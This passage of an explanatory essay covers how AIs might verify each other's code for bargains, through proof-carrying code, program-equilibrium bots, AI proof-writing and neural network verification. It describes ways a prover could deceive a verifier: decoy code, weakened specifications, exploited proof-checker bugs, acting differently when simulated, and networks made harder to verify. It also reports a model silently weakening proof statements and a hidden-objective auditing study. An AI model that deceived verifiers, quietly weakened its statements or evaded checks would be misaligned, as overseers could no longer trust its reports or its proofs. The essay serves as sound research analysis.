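Mutual checking is harder because, as Melo and colleagues point out, checking one computer exhaustively takes a larger one. The step-counting method, for instance, needs room for a copy of the other machine's memory and a counter of about the same length. Two AIs cannot each have twice the other's memory, so they could check each other this way only if the programs that decide the bargain were much smaller than the AIs themselves.

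The size of the input space matters less if the program has a simple structure. A program that ignores its input and outputs "cooperate" has 2^100 possible inputs too, but one sentence of reasoning covers them all. Finite memory doesn't make it practical to verify arbitrary programs, but a prover can choose a program that the verifier can check without an exhaustive search.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

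Alfonseca and colleagues apply these ideas to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They imagine a control system that examines the AI's program and its input, which includes the state of the world. The system must stop the program if running it on that input would harm humans, and let it run otherwise. They argue that no algorithm can do this.

The proof starts with a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and then harms humans. The program does harm if and only if the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem. Given a precise definition of harm, this proof is valid, and it is the same as the proof about T with "harms humans" in place of "cooperates".

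They then move from arbitrary programs to the program of a superintelligence. They assume that such a program could simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

A program may be able to simulate any computation and still be unable to take certain actions. For example, an interpreter might run any program a user types in but only output text on a screen. Nobody can predict everything it will print, but it may be easy to prove that it never operates a motor attached to the same computer, because it contains no instruction that would do so.

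Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible if the goal is to prevent harm in general. Text on a screen can persuade someone to do something terrible, and they discuss the danger of letting a confined AI communicate at all. But the difficulty is then to define harm and predict how people will react, which Rice's theorem does not address. The terms of a bargain can be much narrower, such as "do not transfer this money before Friday", which is easier to specify than "do not harm humans".

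CSER objects to the assumption itself, because designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but we don't consider people unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty could not accept such limits. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not establish. Fox also disputes their conclusion. Using a different formal framework, he finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. His result leaves open the possibility of deciding such questions but does not show how.

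The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. A control system that stopped every harmful run but also some harmless ones would not meet it, although it would protect people just as well. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but as with the cautious checker, all of those errors could be unnecessary refusals.

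### Building from parts with proofs

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. Like CSER, they conclude that designers should build systems that they can prove will behave well, instead of building first and checking afterwards.

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, along with ways of combining them that provably preserve it. By induction, every system built this way has the property, however large it becomes. This yields an infinite supply of systems with proofs and doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. The hard part is finding suitable components. Halting is a favourable case, because a fixed sequence of steps that each halt will also halt. Melo and colleagues observe that an ordinary neural network always halts because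 it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. They leave applying the method to the alignment of language models for later work.

They also describe a filter that works with any program that halts. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the filter substitutes a harmless one that the judge is certain to accept. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, as long as the judge always halts and an acceptable substitute always exists.

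A filter could help two bargaining AIs. Suppose one of the charitable funds routes every payment through a small program that permits transfers only to climate work. The other fund can verify that program without understanding the AI that requests the payments, although it still needs to know that no payment can bypass the filter. If the promise is instead to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, the filter has to predict the counterpart's behaviour, which is the original problem.

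Melo and colleagues recognise that loops weaken these guarantees. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may not. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so a series of acceptable outputs might add up to an unacceptable result. Limiting the total number of steps ensures that the agent halts, but the judge would still have to check the whole series.

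They go too far in claiming that ensuring halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment. That is true if the inputs have a maximum length, as in their neural network example, because a verifier could in principle try them all. It is false for inputs of unlimited length. For example, Q always halts, but no algorithm can decide in general whether programs like it cooperate with everyone.

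They also propose to guarantee halting by giving the AI a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. Unlike a step counter, which stops a program whatever its goals are, this works only if the program acts to avoid the penalty. Someone would have to prove that further claim about its behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting the problem to finite machines that always halt makes it decidable only for one machine at a time. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list exactly the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. An AI that rewrites itself might move from one finite configuration to another, so he wants a guarantee that covers all of them. He adds that checking even a single configuration can be intractable in the worst case.

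A bargain rarely requires a guarantee as broad as the one Rice's theorem rules out. The verifier only has to check one prover, and any rewriting the prover's program does is part of that program's behaviour. The prover can choose a program that provably never changes the part that decides the bargain. This proof would not cover changes that someone else makes to the machine from outside, which belong to the persistence claim.

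All these results take a program's text as given and concern what it computes. No verifier can answer every semantic question about every program, but Stiennon's AI could deceive even one that could, because the verifier would be analyzing the decoy.

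## Code written so that a stranger can check it

Rice's theorem still allows a prover to choose a program that the verifier can check, and to send a proof with it. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1990s so that a computer could run a program from an unknown author without risking damage.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described the method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The owner of a computer publishes a policy, a formal statement of what a program from someone else must never do, such as write to memory that belongs to other programs. The program's author sends it with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer uses the program's text and the policy to derive a mathematical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. It runs the program only after checking that the proof proves exactly that statement.

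The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program or the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives the statement that must hold for the altered version to be safe, and accepts the original proof only if it proves that statement. In early trials, Necula and Peter Lee wrote small programs to filter network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without monitoring.

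Two bargaining AIs could do the same, with the verifier's policy as the specification. Suppose one of the charitable funds sends all its payments through this program:

```
Gate(request):
    if the recipient is on the climate list, pay the recipient
    otherwise, do nothing
```

The other fund wants to know that no sequence of requests can make the program pay anyone who is not on the list. The proof is by induction. Before the first request, the total paid to recipients not on the list is zero. If that total is zero before a request, it is still zero afterwards, because the program pays either someone on the list or nobody. The total is therefore zero after any number of requests.

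This argument covers infinitely many sequences of requests, but a checker only has to confirm that each line is an accepted axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. As Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, anyone can calculate beforehand a limit on the number of steps this check will take.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The crudest method is to try every string of characters in turn. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10^147 strings of 100 characters, and few interesting proofs are that short. Skilled searchers do far better, but after a billion failures they still can't tell whether the next attempt would succeed. The prover has an advantage because it designed the program and presumably knows why it works. It also has to find the proof only once, however many strangers check it later.

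### Verified software, by hand and by machine

Some verified programs are large and in daily use. Yao (2026) mentions two in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, which translates C programs into machine instructions. The seL4 team proved that about 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took roughly 20 person-years.

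The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. This matters to a verifier because a proof about source code is of little use if the compiler introduces an error. Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to many compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code. CompCert's errors were all in parts that the proof didn't cover, and six years of processor time turned up no wrong translation in the verified part.

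A proof that takes 20 person-years would be too slow for most bargains, so it matters how well AI can write proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on writing programs from formal specifications, along with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met them. The models worked in three programming languages and usually had five attempts per task.

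| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to direct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that another reason for the low Lean score is that models were trained more on mathematical theorems than on programs.

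These scores are now out of date. Yao gave GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls per task and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, and the model solved 95% of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark. Part of the rise from 27% comes from the smaller set of tasks and the more generous set-up rather than from better models.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that AI agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 tasks out of 100. Claude Opus 5, on a low effort setting, solved 99 tasks under the benchmark's rules but only 87 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so the verifier should decide for itself which ones to allow.

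Larger programs remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write and verify 43 whole software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. The agents did worst where a specification linked several parts of a project, because they tried to prove each specification separately without building up shared intermediate results. On easier projects, they sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. A prover that wants a stranger's trust should make the same substitution.

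On this evidence, an AI in 2026 could probably write a proof for a program as small as the payment gate within minutes. Proving every part of a large software system is often still impossible in practice, so two AIs would do well to put the terms of their bargain in a small program and verify only that.

### Proving the wrong thing

Even a valid proof is of limited use if the specification omits something that matters. Ye and colleagues give an example in which the specification for bank account software requires every new account to start with a balance of zero. A program that created the account and emptied all the others would meet this requirement. Only further specifications about what happens to the other accounts would exclude it.

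Bursuc and colleagues looked for such gaps in a small random sample of their models' successes. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In these cases, the proofs were valid but established something other than what people had intended.

*AxDafny* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these 52 programs into Python and ran the problems' ordinary tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The most likely explanation is that the specifications defined the correct answer without limiting the time or memory needed to reach it, although the translation into Python may also have slowed the programs. A program proven to make a payment could therefore still break an agreement by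 paying after the deadline.

Whoever writes a proof may also change the statement being proved. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had a language model write proofs for a compiler and found that the model sometimes weakened a statement to make it easier to prove, without telling them. The proof checker could not detect this, because the weaker statements were true.

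A treacherous prover could do this on purpose. Suppose it offers to prove that it will transfer the money whenever the counterpart's confirmation arrives before a deadline. If the deadline has already passed, the proof is trivial and the prover will never pay. Necula's arrangement guards against this because the party at risk writes the policy. A verifier should likewise write its own specification, or at least read the prover's carefully.

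It can also test its draft specification by trying to write a program that satisfies every clause and still betrays it. Ye and colleagues used a related method on their benchmark, letting agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### Fooling the checker

Lean's checker has had faults like the seven that Stérin found in Rocq.

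The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (22 July 2026) reports that Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem. The fault did not affect comparator, a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

Six days later they fixed a bug that did affect comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Ramana Kumar had found it. According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean had accepted it.

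More errors came to light in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as correct because of a text-handling error outside the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a falsehood, two in the kernel and one in the software underneath it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models.

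The developers point out that these last three faults need deliberately constructed input, so someone checking their own honest work would not run into them. However, a stranger with something to gain could construct such input and send it to a verifier as a proof. The developers fixed Kumar's fault within an hour of the report, but even a quick fix may come too late for a verifier that meets its counterpart only once.

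Running the proof through a second checker helps, but an attacker can look for a different fault in each checker. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean, did not share Kumar's fault, but it had an unrelated one at the time, and the developers warned that a single proof could exploit both. Different programmers can also make the same mistake. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of the faults from September.

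As another precaution, the verifier could require proofs in a very simple logic. Kumar's fault was in how Lean handles an elaborate way of defining new kinds of data, a feature that the proof about the payment gate does not need. A checker that supports only basic arithmetic and induction could be short enough for the verifier to read line by line, or even to write on its own. Some proofs would be harder to express in this logic, but a prover with a simple program should be able to do it.

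### Programs that depend on each other

The payment gate ignores the counterpart's program. A program that cooperates only with cooperators has to predict what its counterpart will do, and the counterpart may be doing the same.

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but two programs that predict each other this way never finish. Suppose two AIs submit programs, A and B, and each program runs the other on its own text and copies the result. A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and so on, with each run waiting for the next one to finish.

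A program can reason about its counterpart instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues call their version FairBot. It searches for a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though their searches seem to lead back to the same regress, where A needs a proof that B will find a proof that A will find a proof, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of the question of what two such programs would do, and around 95% predicted that the search would fail and both would defect.

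The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can express facts about programs and about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "□P implies P", where □P means "the system contains a proof of P", then it can prove P. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated this with a cure that works if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this about the cure and reasons in the right way will come to believe that it works, and so will recover.

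Suppose different designers wrote two FairBots, A and B, in different styles. Let a be the statement that A cooperates with B, and b the statement that B cooperates with A.

1. From A's text, the system proves that □b implies a.
2. From B's text, it proves that □a implies b.
3. A proof of "a and b" can easily be turned into a proof of either half, so the system proves that □(a and b) implies both □a and □b.
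4. Combining these, the system proves that □(a and b) implies (a and b).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves (a and b).

A proof of b therefore exists, so A finds it and cooperates, and B does the same with a proof of a. The derivation uses only the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Differences in comments or programming language don't matter, so FairBot avoids the main weakness of the text-equality program. The derivation does assume that both programs use the same proof system, but two strangers could agree on a proof system much more easily than on every character of a program.

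Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. In Critch and colleagues' outline, this sentence, Ψ, is "If the system proves this sentence, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the system proves Ψ. It can then also prove that it has proved Ψ, and from these two facts it can prove that both programs will cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if the system proves Ψ, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves Ψ, and both programs cooperate.

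### Searches that have to stop

Barasz and colleagues let their programs search forever, which no real machine can do. In Critch's version, the programs search only proofs of at most k characters. Suppose a statement p[k] depends on k, and the proof system can prove, for every k above some number, that p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Critch showed that the system can then prove p[k] for every sufficiently large k, if f(k) grows at least as fast as some multiple of log k.

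Critch and colleagues apply this to DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), which is FairBot with a limit, k, on its proof search. Two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large enough. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, because a sound proof system cannot prove that a defector cooperates.

This guarantee depends on the checker being sound. If a fault like those in Lean allowed a short proof of any statement, DUPOC could find a false proof that a defector will cooperate. The defector's designer wouldn't have to send anything, since DUPOC searches for proofs itself.

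Searching through proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so the designers can put the right proof first, and both programs will then cooperate in a fraction of a second. This is close to Necula's proposal, since somebody finds the proof beforehand and the program only checks it. Critch and colleagues left open how different two such programs could be and still finish quickly on an ordinary computer.

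CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", searches for a proof that its counterpart will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Using the same mathematics, Critch and colleagues prove that two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large. This may be surprising, since CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC and neither copy has any reason to attack.

Let p be the statement that the two CUPODs defect. If a short enough proof of p exists, both find it and defect, which makes p true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove p by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The search therefore succeeds, and it doesn't matter what CUPOD would do if it failed.

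CUPOD cooperates only when it fails to prove that its counterpart will defect. With a proof limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is short enough. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Two AIs with policies like CUPOD's might therefore cooperate while they can't read each other's code and defect once they can. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt something more like DUPOC before revealing their inner workings.

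Other variations turn out better. One program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's. Two copies of it cooperate, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever, and the program also cooperates with DUPOC. The results also hold when the programs act with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 98% for q = 0.99.

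### Simulation with a random stop

Caspar Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work without proofs. With a small probability e, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart's code against its own and copies the counterpart's move.

When two such programs meet, each run has a chance e of ending the chain of calls. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the one it called, so both players cooperate. The chain averages 1/e calls. If e is 0.05, the average is 20 calls, and about one chain in 170 is longer than 100.

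A designer gains nothing by submitting a less cooperative program. Suppose that program cooperates with probability q when it faces Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. With the payoffs from the first section, the designer's average payoff is

1 + 2[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q.

At e = 0.05, this is 1.1 + 0.9q. Its maximum is 2, when q is 1, and a designer whose program always defects gets only 1.1. The simplicity of Oesterheld's program has a small drawback, because the program cooperates with a pure defector one time in twenty, which DUPOC never does.

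The calculation assumes that the counterpart's program cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. This is true in the theory, where the program's only input is text. A real program that could check a clock or use a network connection might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter, so the verifier would have to control everything the program can observe.

Larger groups are also a problem, because each program that does not stop has to run every other player's program. With three players and e = 0.05, each run leads to 1.9 more on average, so the total keeps growing. The players would need a larger e or some way to coordinate when they stop.

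### Language models as players

These programs are a few lines long, and their designers understood the theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied what happens when language models design the programs. They tested whether models could classify other programs' strategies and predict what those programs would do. They also had models submit programs that could read each other's code, in repeated games between pairs and in an evolutionary setting where more successful strategies spread.

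Some of the models' programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. So two language models won't necessarily cooperate just because each can read the other's program. A model that reads a program and judges it friendly is making a prediction that a deceptive author can try to manipulate, whereas DUPOC cooperates only if it has a proof. Critch and colleagues argue that their theorems could apply to reasoners that don't use formal logic, provided these can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about the resources those derivations require. No theorem guarantees that a language model's reasoning is reliable enough for this.

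### Turning away willing partners

None of these programs contradicts Rice's theorem, because none of them correctly sorts every possible counterpart. DUPOC and the text-equality program avoid betrayal by refusing some partners that would have cooperated. A program that simulates its counterpart also has to refuse some cooperative partners if it sets a deadline, and any real program must set one.

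| Program | When it cooperates | A willing partner it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Text-equality program | The two texts are identical | A copy of itself with one added comment |
| DUPOC | It finds a proof of at most k characters that the counterpart cooperates | A cooperator whose shortest proof is longer than k |
| Oesterheld's program, with a deadline | The simulated counterpart cooperates in time, or the random stop occurs | A cooperator that takes longer than the deadline, except when the random stop occurs |

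CUPOD makes the opposite mistake. It never refuses a partner that would have cooperated, but it cooperates with any defector whose defection it can't prove. For an AI that stands to lose 99 units by disarming alone, wrongly cooperating is much more dangerous than wrongly refusing.

The program T from the previous section, which runs some machine M and then cooperates, shows why DUPOC refuses to cooperate with some programs. If M is the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, T eventually cooperates. A proof that recorded every step would be at least tens of millions of characters long, so a DUPOC limited to a million characters would defect unless a much shorter proof existed.

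DUPOC may be unable to prove that a program will cooperate, even if the program is short and does cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD would cooperate because its search for a proof of defection had failed, and it is hard for DUPOC to prove that another program's search will fail.

A highly capable AI would find proofs for many partners that a weaker one would refuse, but it would still refuse infinitely many possible programs that provably cooperate. Kang and Kim consider any system in which one component proposes candidate proofs, a checker tests them, and the system gives up after a limited number of attempts. If the checker is sound, the system is always right when it accepts. But if no algorithm can decide which cases have a proof, the system gives up on infinitely many that do, however good its proposals are.

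## When the program is a neural network

Somebody chose each of the few lines in DUPOC and the payment gate, but nobody chose the rules by which a present-day AI makes decisions. Its developers wrote a training procedure, which produced a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. If such an AI sent a verifier all the source code its developers wrote, the verifier would still have little idea what the AI would do.

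### What a full disclosure contains

The code that runs a language model is short. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, which can run models from Meta's Llama 2 family, is about 700 lines of C. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with the model's weights layer by layer, mostly by multiplying and adding, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

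Any model with the same layout can use the same code. If a developer trained one copy of a Llama 2 model to keep agreements and another to break them, a text-equality program that compared only the code would cooperate with both, because the copies differ only in their weights. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Knowing the weights isn't enough either. Suppose the two charitable funds use the same model. One owner starts every session with the instruction "Keep all agreements with other funds", and the other adds "until their money arrives". The weights are identical, but the second fund defects. Notes the model keeps from earlier sessions can have the same effect, and so can its tools, such as a program that makes bank transfers. The table lists what a prover would have to disclose, with an example of what each part could conceal.

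| Part of the program | What it could conceal |
|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | A rule that sends some requests to a different model |
| Weights | A tendency to defect in rare situations |
| Prompt | An instruction to break the agreement after the other side pays |
| Memory | A plan from an earlier session |
| Tools | A payment tool that reports success without paying |
| Program that calls the model | A step that discards the model's answer |
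| Rule for picking tokens | A fixed choice disguised as chance |

Some of these parts change with every message, so a disclosure may be out of date before the verifier finishes reading it. Tests of which model is answering can help check the identity claim, but they don't show what that model will do next.

If two AIs have the same weights, prompt and memory, use no random numbers and run on identical hardware, they will give the same answer to the same question. Checking for this doesn't require understanding the weights, but like the text-equality test, it fails if anything differs, even a line in each prompt saying which side the AI represents.

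### A single pass through the network

A single pass through the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next token, always ends, and the number of prompts up to any given length is finite. Questions about what a fixed network does in one pass on those prompts are therefore decidable in principle by trying them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to try, and a prompt describing a bargain would be much longer.

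The verifier could reason about the network's structure instead. Many networks are made of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the verifier knew which units output zero, the rest of the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers handle quickly. But each unit's output can be either zero or positive, so 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

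Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output fall within given limits. There is probably no fast method that works in every case, because it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, in which the task is to make a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" all true at once. A small network can represent such a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

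ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Give the network one such unit for each clause, and let its first output be 1 minus their sum. This output reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

The inputs could also take values such as one half, which is neither true nor false. To rule this out, let the second output be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. For x between 0 and 1, this term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Any set of inputs that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then a solution to the puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that Edoardo Manino built in a similar way. Half of them encode puzzles that have a solution, and the other half encode puzzles that have none.

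If a network misbehaves on some input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. But to show that no such input exists, a prover needs an argument that covers every possible input, and most computer scientists believe that for some networks no short argument exists. A prover with such a network could be safe to deal with and still have no proof small enough to send, which limits how much proof-carrying code can help it.

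### Models that run in a loop

In an AI agent, another program calls the model repeatedly, stores some of its output and feeds it back in later. Dale Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that this can turn a language model into a general-purpose computer without changing its weights. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and wrote prompts that made it imitate, one step at a time, a Turing machine that can carry out any computation. The machine has only 15 states and 2 symbols, so he could check every kind of step it takes. A year later, Schuurmans and two colleagues obtained a similar result for a model that had no external memory and kept reading and extending its own text.

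Rice's theorem therefore applies again, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for arbitrary memory contents, whether the looped model will eventually cooperate. In Schuurmans's experiment, the weights served as an interpreter for a program stored in memory. A prover that disclosed its weights but kept the notes in its memory private might have withheld the program that determines whether it cooperates.

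Limiting the number of calls makes such questions decidable again, as a step counter does for ordinary programs, but the number of cases grows enormously. If the model receives a new ten-token message at each of five steps, there are 10^250 possible sequences of messages.

### What verification tools can prove

The worst case may be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify networks trained for practical use. Researchers have tested this every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. Often the inputs are all the pictures that differ only slightly from a given photograph, and the claim is that the network gives each the right label. Other claims in 2026 were that an output stays within certain bounds, that a larger input never produces a smaller output, or that a system controlled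 by a network remains stable.

The basic method calculates limits on each unit's output and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. For example, a toy network might add the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2. If the verifier needs to prove that the sum never exceeds 1, it can split the problem at x = 0. When x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. When x is at most 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. Together the cases prove the claim, but each split can double the work. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both 2025 and 2026, uses a far more refined version of this method.

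Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks give an idea of the scale.

| Networks | Number of weights | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point near a sentence's rewordings gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turning advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
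| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the label |

VGGNet-16 was also the largest network in the previous round, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest Llama 2 model is about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16. Language models are built on transformers, which are hard to verify, so the researchers who proposed the third set in the table made their transformers shallow and narrow. Some of the competition's image generators are also transformers. Their set includes networks of up to 68 million weights, but only five input numbers vary.

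The sentence classifiers come closest to the problem of checking a language model. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its designers used a language model to reword each sentence in several ways and another network to turn every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the results and used the tools to check whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A proof would cover only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, and not the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers. A new rewording might also fall outside the box.

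A bargain would require proof of a different kind of claim, that the network will keep an agreement. The set of images that differ only slightly from a photograph is easy to define mathematically, but nobody has written a formula that identifies which token sequences count as keeping an agreement. A verification tool would need that formula even if it could handle a network of any size.

Even small networks can take too long to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test by Konstantin Kaulen on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Of 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time. For the worst network, the figure was 14%.

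A prover could make verification slower on purpose. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It finds units that are always at zero or always above it for the inputs in question, and replaces them with units that a verification tool has to split into cases. Li and Nguyen use it to create harder tests, but it also shows that two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

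The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and one benchmark contains hidden violations that standard searches tend to miss. A subtler problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different software may add the same numbers in a different order. If an output is extremely close to the limit, the network may meet the specification on one machine and violate it on another. The organisers settle such cases by naming one software version as the reference. Two strangers could do the same, provided the prover then uses that version for the real decision.

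The verifier doesn't have to rely on a tool from the prover. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. An AI might soon be able to build its own good verification tool before it meets another AI.

### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The tools in the competition don't use any knowledge of how a network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then worked out how the networks did it. A computer can prove how often a network is right by trying every possible list, but there are 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the researchers wanted much shorter proofs.

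The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, though the guarantee improved when that understanding matched the network more closely. The main obstacle was noise. A network follows its method only approximately, and each small deviation may be harmless, but a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push toward a wrong answer at once.

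In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied this approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Their proofs took about a third of the time needed to try every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is impressive for networks that nobody designed by hand, but the saving is modest and the task is tiny. A 95% guarantee also allows up to 720 wrong answers, and in a bargain, a dishonest prover could arrange for the one case that matters to be among them.

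### Interpretability as evidence

Most interpretability research studies a network's internal workings without trying to prove anything about them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of components estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Nothing suggests that it was lying, but its account was wrong, so even a sincere prover may describe its own network incorrectly. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

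Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to a verifier's task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with the hidden goal of doing whatever the systems that scored its answers were known to overrate. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

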